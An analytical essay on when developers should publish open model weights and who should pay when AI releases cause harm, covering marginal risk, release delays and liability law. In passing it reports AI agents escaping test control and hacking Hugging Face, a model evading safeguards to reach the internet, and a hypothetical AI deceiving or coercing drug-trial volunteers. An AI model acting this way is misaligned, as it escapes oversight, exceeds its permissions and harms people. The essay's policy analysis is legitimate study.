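*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary by Ben Brooks in AI Frontiers, argues that companies had settled too readily on publishing weights only for models behind the frontier. Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent the most capable AI from a few firms. Open weights let people adapt a model to their own work, and by August 2025 they had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

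Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses of open models that a commercial host might never have served. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. But a model that fits on a phone is far less capable than a frontier model, so a developer could keep the weights of its strongest models private without affecting those farmers.

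Hosting also reduces the loss from delay, because most people can still use the model. Suppose open weights are worth 12 per period and hosted access 10. Publishing the weights at once then yields 24 − 16 = 8. Hosting for one period, and then publishing the weights if the model is safe, yields 0.8 × 22 = 17.6, because the benefit and harm cancel out if the model is dangerous. Open weights would have to be worth far more than hosted access for publishing at once to be the better choice.

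### If a rival will publish anyway

Now suppose that a rival will publish an equally capable model, with the same dangers, after one period whatever the first developer learns. Waiting then doesn't avoid the expected loss of 16, so it yields 8 − 16 = −8, or −6 counting the use people would get from the rival's model in the dangerous case. Publishing now still yields 4. By waiting, the developer would keep a useful model from people without preventing any harm.

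This is the reasoning behind marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned it into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor identifies a specific threat, asks how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and looks for evidence of what open models add. The assessor also considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to estimate the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse.

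Because of this uncertainty, Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce by less burdensome means. Banks can block fraudulent payments, for example, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests. He accepts that developers might have to obtain outside evaluations before release and document their reasons for going ahead.

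Part of Brooks's evidence is out of date, at least for hacking. He wrote in 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages", but Claude Mythos Preview was writing working exploits by April 2026, and an open model followed. When programmers repair a flaw in the Firefox browser, they publish the corrected code before most users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such repairs into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

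Whether a rival will publish an equal model depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January on its general index of capability, or about the difference in score between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In September, Mozilla cited the same average and got 4.4 months from its own analysis of the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI had estimated about three months in October 2025, so the gap had not closed.

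The gap between open models and the frontier is wider in hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months.

These figures compare released models, so a company with a much stronger unreleased model may have longer before anyone matches it. But a company that releases a hosted model and then spends a year deciding whether to publish the weights should expect someone else to have published an equally capable model by then.

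### Small additions and the least cautious developer

Marginal reasoning makes sense for a single decision, because a developer cannot undo earlier releases by withholding a new one. But if every developer reasons this way, small additions accumulate. For example, if each new open model makes attackers 5 per cent more capable, twenty releases make them about 2.7 times as capable.

A developer can guard against this by using a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without frontier AI. But a fixed baseline has the opposite fault, since it can block the release of a model that adds nothing because an equivalent model is already public. An assessor therefore needs both comparisons, as DeepSeek's policy requires.

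A related problem arises even when everyone is careful and means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine several people who can each take a step that affects everyone. Each judges honestly but imperfectly whether the step would do good. Whoever is most optimistic takes it, so the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone takes a harmful step by mistake.

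If each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one will publish it is 41 per cent. With ten developers it is 65 per cent. Developers who rely on similar tests tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures but also makes it less likely that one of them will notice another's error. This problem is worse for open weights than for hosted models, because a developer who misjudges a hosted model can withdraw it.

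Bostrom and his co-authors advise people in this position to give weight to the others' judgment. If nine developers have decided not to publish similar weights, the tenth should suspect that it has missed something. This advice is good when the nine have held back for safety, but weaker in the AI industry, where a company that sells hosted access has a commercial reason to keep its weights private however safe they are. The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of ten regulators could block a release, the most pessimistic would decide, and useful models would stay unpublished.

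If two developers cared only about the public and trusted each other to wait, both would do best to wait, since waiting yields 8 and publishing yields 4. If either expects the other to publish regardless, it should publish now. They need a way to assure each other that they will wait, which is one reason some companies ask for legislation that would also bind their competitors.

### What defenders can do with the time

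Waiting can be worthwhile even if nothing will stop the rival, as long as people use the time to prepare. If defenders cut the loss from a dangerous model from 80 to 10, waiting yields 6, again better than publishing now. Waiting is better whenever they get the loss below 20. If the developer hosts the model in the meantime, the yield rises to 16 − 2 = 14, and defenders can use the model to look for weaknesses.

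How much defenders can do during a delay depends on the danger. In computer security, a six-month lead is long enough to find and repair many flaws, though GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that the repairs also have to reach users. In biology, defenders may need to develop vaccines or persuade DNA suppliers in many countries to screen their orders, which could take years. If so, a four-month delay would accomplish little by itself.

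### The American debate over open weights

In the United States, the possibility that a Chinese rival will publish anyway has dominated the argument. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that the rapid rise of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had renewed concern in Washington. Officials were considering procurement restrictions and security warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. That month, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. They argued that restrictions would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese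 systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*).

MacCarthy objected to the exclusion of open models from the government's voluntary testing, but that exclusion may not last. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported it in early August. About a week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026) said that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unresolved.

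Meanwhile, Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). By mid-October the government had not placed Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, a step that would restrict American dealings with them (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

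The companies are right that restricting only American developers could leave the public with the risks of open models and fewer of the benefits. But that argument is not enough to justify publishing an American model that is well ahead of every Chinese one, because doing so would bring the danger forward by months that defenders could have used. Discouraging American businesses from using Chinese models would do even less to prevent misuse, since criminals can ignore procurement rules. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

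### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down, but news reports differed on what it had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, linked a six-week delay to a model's public release. The passage from Amodei's essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, links it to pretraining, the initial stage of training, for the company's next model. Anthropic had moved this pretraining from November to January.

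*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, in addition to holding back training. The pause has no fixed length and will last until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse. The company had also restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

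The release pause resembles the delays in the example, except that Anthropic is waiting to improve its safeguards as well as to learn. Delaying pretraining protects an earlier choice, which is whether to offer only hosted access. The developer loses that choice if someone steals the model's weights, which can happen as soon as they exist. Anthropic said it would use the six weeks mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied in January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had delayed training in September because an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

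Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also about a third of the average gap between closed and open models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the delay would achieve less. In his group's model of AI progress, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, partly because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. He expects more from Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout a period of rapid progress.

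Lifland's figure is a good reason not to treat the pretraining delay as a pause in AI progress. But it is weak evidence of whether the delay was worthwhile, because in six weeks Anthropic could make its weights much harder to steal, without slowing progress at all.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models to safety work, which is harder to explain as routine. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC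 News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would burden its smaller competitors. In remarks translated in InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), he says that proposed legislation the company circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. He argues that because the total includes later training, a start-up that fine-tuned an open model of that size would face the same audits as Anthropic. Amodei says he supports rules aimed only or disproportionately at frontier companies.

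*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. It calls instead for a law that would slow every leading American developer. Such a law would give each company some of the assurance it needs to wait, and would also protect Anthropic's lead. Whichever of these matters more to Amodei, Congress can fix the problem Sacks describes by writing a higher threshold into the law.

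## Who should pay when a release goes wrong

Some releases will harm people however carefully developers time them, and if nobody compensates the victims, they bear the loss themselves. Rittel and Webber's claim that a planner "has no right to be wrong" may not settle whether the developer should pay. Being liable can mean being open to blame, having to explain yourself, or having to pay, and an argument for one of these may not support the others.

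### Blame, explanation and payment

In November 1905 a steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm began. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing ropes as they wore out, and the waves threw it against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's Supreme Court agreed that leaving the dock would have been unwise. It still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage, because the company had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense. A person can therefore owe money without having done anything wrong. By contrast, a driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing deserves blame but owes nobody compensation.

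People can also owe an explanation before anyone has decided whether they were at fault. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, fifteen states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, though a good explanation might have cleared the company. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the same duty inside a company by requiring a developer to specify who oversees the most serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance, according to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Otherwise a company can accept responsibility in general while no particular person has to explain a decision.

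Rittel and Webber grant immunity for refuted hypotheses only to scientists who have worked properly. Lacking immunity does not make someone guilty, since a diplomat without it can be tried and acquitted. So even if planners have no such immunity, working properly might still excuse them, though the natural reading is that it does not.

Proposition 10 is a good reason to hold developers answerable for their releases. Rittel and Webber justify it by saying that a plan's effects matter to the people it touches. That justification also supports compensation, because an injured person needs the money whether or not the developer was careless. It is a much weaker reason to blame a developer that took every reasonable care.

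### Whether ignorance excuses a developer

The one-shot argument seems to weaken the case for blaming a developer when a release goes wrong. With no chance to learn by trial and error, the developer may have had no way of knowing that the release would fail, and people normally excuse ignorance that nobody could have avoided.

But some ignorance is avoidable. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyesight by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know the danger, but only because he has not read the latest medical journals, and people can blame him for that earlier failure. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a little like this, since the company had not used an existing kind of test. A developer has a better excuse if no existing test could have revealed how its model would fail.

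Even that developer usually knows that something might go wrong, though it cannot predict what, and chooses to go ahead. That choice does not make the developer careless, because a reasonable person may take a risk for a good enough reason, but it raises the question of why somebody else should pay if the risk turns out badly.

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that people who impose one-sided risks on others should pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. He thought drivers should not have to pay for every accident, because they expose one another to roughly equal risks. But a company that uses dynamite next to a row of houses should pay for the damage, since the residents pose no such danger to the company. A frontier developer is in much the same position as the dynamite company, at least towards people who do not use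 its models. For example, a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-assisted fraud poses no comparable danger to the developer.

The lack of a chance to learn makes a developer's honest mistake easier to forgive, but it also strengthens the case for making the developer pay, because the public suffers the harm from what the developer didn't know. If that harm is irreversible, money may be the only remedy left.

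### Luck

Suppose two developers run the same tests, get the same results and publish equally capable models. A terrorist happens to download the first developer's model and uses it to kill a thousand people, while nobody does anything terrible with the other. Both developers behaved identically, but most people would judge the first developer more harshly.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams called this problem moral luck. Nagel, in *Moral Luck* (1979), compares two careless drivers, one of whom kills a child who happens to be in the road. If people deserve blame only for what they control, both drivers deserve the same amount. Williams's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He argued that the driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, and that something would be wrong with him if he didn't. The driver might also want to do something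 for the child's family.

Separating payment from blame makes the question much easier. The two developers deserve the same blame, which may be none, but only one has victims to compensate. If this seems unfair to the unlucky developer, insurance can help, because both companies would pay similar premiums and the insurer would pay the claims. Rittel told planners to find accomplices willing to share the risk, and an insurer is a useful one because it may refuse to cover a plan that looks too dangerous.

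Proposition 10 does not fit well with blaming two developers equally for taking the same risk, because under it a planner is "wrong" only when things turn out badly. Anyone who wants to prevent disasters should also ask the developer whose release happened to do no harm to explain its decision.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a rule of negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand set out a test for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. If an extra safety test costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, it prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent.

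To apply the negligence test, a court must determine which precautions were available and how well they would have worked. That is hard when experts disagree and the developer holds most of the evidence. Under a negligence rule, victims also pay for any harm that occurs even though the developer took reasonable care.

Under strict liability, the developer pays no matter how careful it was. The court does not have to decide which tests the developer should have run, though the victim still has to show that the model caused the harm. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no judge would have thought of, and to release fewer dangerous models.

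American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous (in older usage, "ultrahazardous") activities such as blasting. They generally ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it carries a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI qualifies because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

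Whether AI is uncommon depends on which activity a court considers. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so strict liability seems more appropriate for training and releasing those models than for every use of them. Even then, a chatbot's poor tax advice would be an odd reason to call the whole business abnormally dangerous. A court could limit strict liability to the dangers that make frontier models unusual, such as help with hacking or biological weapons.

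Plaintiffs often rely on both rules at once. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit in California, combines strict product liability and negligence claims over the same alleged design defects and missing warnings. Florida's suit over ChatGPT makes similar claims and adds fraud and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) names Altman personally as a defendant.

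One worry about strict liability is that a developer would pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 20 and causes expected harm of 16. If its developer can charge customers for only half the benefits, it earns 10, expects to pay 16, and keeps the model private, although the public would have gained 4 overall. But any company whose product is worth more than its price receives only part of the benefit, and such companies still have to pay for the damage they do. If a government thinks a model is worth releasing despite its risks, it can subsidise the developer directly, rather than making the victims do so by leaving them uncompensated.

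Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports other worries, including that the rule might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last is plausible because a developer that must pay for harm a customer causes with its model may prefer to do the customer's job itself so that it can supervise the model.

### Harm too large to pay for

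Both rules give a company a financial reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, which is an expected loss to society of $100 billion. If the company has only $1 trillion, it goes bankrupt after paying that much, so its own expected payment is $10 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

Suppose the company can halve the risk for $8 billion. That would save society $50 billion, but under strict liability it would save the company only $5 billion, so a company interested only in profit would not do it. Negligence works better here. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, spending the $8 billion frees the company from liability and saves it an expected $10 billion. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that negligence can have this advantage when a defendant cannot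 pay in full. But the court must know which precaution to require, and the advantage disappears if the precaution costs $20 billion, even though society would still want the company to take it.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate, or if it would destroy the legal system that would award damages. Since a court could not make the developer pay after such a disaster, he proposes that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The amount would be based on the uninsurable risk the developer took when it released the model.

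Weil gives the example of an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Compensating them may be fairly cheap. But the accident shows that the developer released a system willing to harm people to finish a task, and it was partly luck that the task was small.

In the $10 trillion example, the company's expected payment is $90 billion too low. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the same fault will first cause a small accident, a court can make up the difference by awarding $900 billion in punitive damages after that accident, which the company can just about pay. If the chance is 5 per cent, the award has to be $1.8 trillion. The company cannot pay that much, so its expected payment is still too low. Weil's proposal therefore works best against dangers that are likely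 to cause a small accident first.

The court would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe that did not happen. If it put the chance at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the award would fall from $900 billion to $90 billion. Judges would have to choose between these figures using evidence from experts who can barely agree on whether a model is aligned. American law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual losses would be constitutional.

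Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. This would make more money available for compensation than the developer has, and an insurer might demand better safeguards before agreeing to cover a release. American nuclear power companies also pool their risks. Each buys insurance for its own reactors, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute. AI companies in such a pool would have a reason to check on one another. But no pool is likely to cover $10 trillion, and payments cannot compensate the dead. Liability can make a developer more careful about such risks, but it is a poor substitute for stopping a release that is too dangerous.

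### Europe's new product liability law

A new European law applies much of this reasoning to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies put on the EU market or into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the September text of the same law, calls liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The law counts AI systems as products whether people download them or use them through a hosted service.

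The claimant has to prove that the model was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Deciding whether a chatbot is defective could involve much the same argument about reasonable tests and safeguards as a negligence case. A court can presume a defect if the developer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, and can ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove.

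The law covers death, injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, and some losses of property and data. A user who had a psychotic episode because of a sycophantic model might therefore have a claim. The defrauded pensioner probably would not, because the law does not cover purely financial losses. A company in Hugging Face's position would not have a claim either, since only natural persons can claim.

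Developers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect. This resembles the excuse of unavoidable ignorance, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the developer knew. OpenAI could not have used the defence to excuse its lack of a sycophancy test that another company already had. The defence is also hard to reconcile with a recital under which a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Individual countries may remove the defence for particular kinds of product when the public interest justifies it, so European lawmakers have not fully agreed on whether ignorance should excuse a developer.

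A manufacturer stays responsible for longer if it keeps control of the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that hosts its model cannot escape liability by arguing that the model was safe at launch and that a later update made it dangerous. It must also keep up with new knowledge about defects for as long as it controls the model.

Published weights are harder to classify. The developer can release a better version but cannot install it on other people's machines. If a court decides that the developer gave up control on the day of publication, it will judge the defect by what anyone could have known then. Choosing a form of release that it could not correct would therefore reduce the developer's liability for defects that became discoverable only later. That is hard to reconcile with the view that people who take irreversible steps should bear the consequences.

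The law also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects a student who uploads a model as a hobby. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service, because supplying something for free can still be commercial. The company's model may also not count as open source if the licence restricts what people can do with it.

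Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. These limits are long for software, but the pupils in Rittel and Webber's example live with the effects of a bad curriculum for longer.

The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new one, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development as well as finished products. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm before a model reaches the market.

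### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over harm of that kind, an attack on Hugging Face that came from the company's own tests. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. He argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

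Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count many more violations, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

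The suit is therefore mainly an attempt to make OpenAI explain itself and change its behaviour. According to Xinhua, Bonta says the company acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. He also accuses it of refusing to give investigators the details. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

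If other companies have the same problem, that is a reason to investigate them too. A shared problem helps OpenAI's defence only if it shows that no reasonable company could have prevented the attack. Bonta still has to prove these allegations.

Other American rules are unsettled. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new regulations, but that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents acting on their own. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. If the government relies on lawsuits to make companies careful, the companies need to know what they can be sued for.

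### Who answers for modified weights

Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses to help with fraud. Somebody fine-tunes it to remove the refusals and uploads the result, and a criminal uses that version to defraud a thousand people. The criminal is to blame, but he may be impossible to find and unable to pay. The person who removed the refusals made the crime easier, but may be anonymous. The original developer is easy to find and has the money to compensate the victims, but that alone is not a reason to make it pay.

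A better reason is that the developer could foresee the modification. People strip the safeguards from open models so often that a developer publishing a capable one should expect it. American courts generally do not excuse a careless defendant because a criminal intervened, if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This argument could fairly be made against a developer that leaves dangerous knowledge in a model and relies on refusals to keep it from criminals, but not against one whose model became dangerous only after someone spent a million dollars teaching it new skills.

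Under the new European Parliament and Council directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. A business that fine-tunes an open model into a medical adviser would therefore be liable for a defect in the adviser, unless the defect was in a part the business had not changed. If the original model was also defective, its developer can be liable too, and a criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability.

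Where no product safety rule says which modifications are substantial, a change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. OpenAI foresaw malicious fine-tuning and tried it before publishing gpt-oss. Read literally, this condition could leave a developer that studied the danger with more responsibility than one that never thought about it. A court could avoid that result by treating the failure to consider such an obvious modification as evidence that the original model was defective.

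The victims may not even know which model the criminal used. California's Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), brought by a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES, and she could not identify the one that had made her mother's pills. The court allowed such plaintiffs to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

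A court could divide the cost among developers of open models in the same way, which would also answer a company's excuse that criminals would have used a rival's model instead. But DES was essentially the same drug whoever made it, while models differ, so a developer that filtered dangerous data out of its training set should pay less than one that did not.

Stolen weights are a different case because the developer never chose to publish them. Under the European Parliament and Council recitals, a manufacturer is not liable if it can prove that someone else removed the product from the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. That is reasonable when thieves defeat good security. A developer that protected its weights poorly has a much weaker moral claim to that exemption, and a victim might still be able to sue it for negligence under national law.

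### Whether liability discourages disclosure

A developer that expects every admitted mistake to cost it money may stop admitting mistakes. Its lawyers may tell staff not to write down their doubts, and it may avoid running tests whose results could appear in court. Other developers then repeat errors they could have learned from. This would be a serious loss in a field where companies have discovered several dangerous behaviours only by accident.

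Aviation deals with the problem partly by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and others report dangerous incidents in confidence, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of a violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for anyone who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and the person had no other recent violations. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

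NASA runs the aviation reporting system, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. An equivalent for AI might let companies and their employees report near misses to a body with no power to fine them. It would need to handle concealment differently, because people notice when an aircraft crashes, but the victims of an AI agent may not know who harmed them. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Confidential reporting should therefore not let a company withhold the facts its victims need to make a claim.

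Protecting people who report mistakes does not prevent victims from being compensated. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must pay damages up to a fixed amount for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight, even if it was not negligent. It can avoid paying more by proving that it was not negligent. Passengers or their families therefore get some money without having to prove that a pilot was at fault, and pilots can still report their mistakes to NASA. The new European directive gives developers a narrower protection, since updating a model does not by itself prove that the old version was defective.

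Very large damages make this separation harder to maintain, because a company will fear them whether or not anyone calls them a punishment. This is a particular problem for Weil's proposal, which relies on small accidents coming to light but gives companies a strong reason to hide them. Suppose the company with $1 trillion has an even chance of keeping an accident secret. Even if a court takes everything it has when the secret comes out, the expected cost of hiding the accident is only $500 billion. The company will therefore report the accident only if it would then pay less than $500 billion, well below the $900 billion needed to make it take the larger risk seriously.

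Criminal penalties for executives who conceal accidents would not depend on how much money the company had. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several American senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face criminal as well as civil liability when the models are misused. The threat of prison makes more sense against people who hide an accident than against people who made an honest mistake, because people who feared prison for a mistake might decide to hide it.
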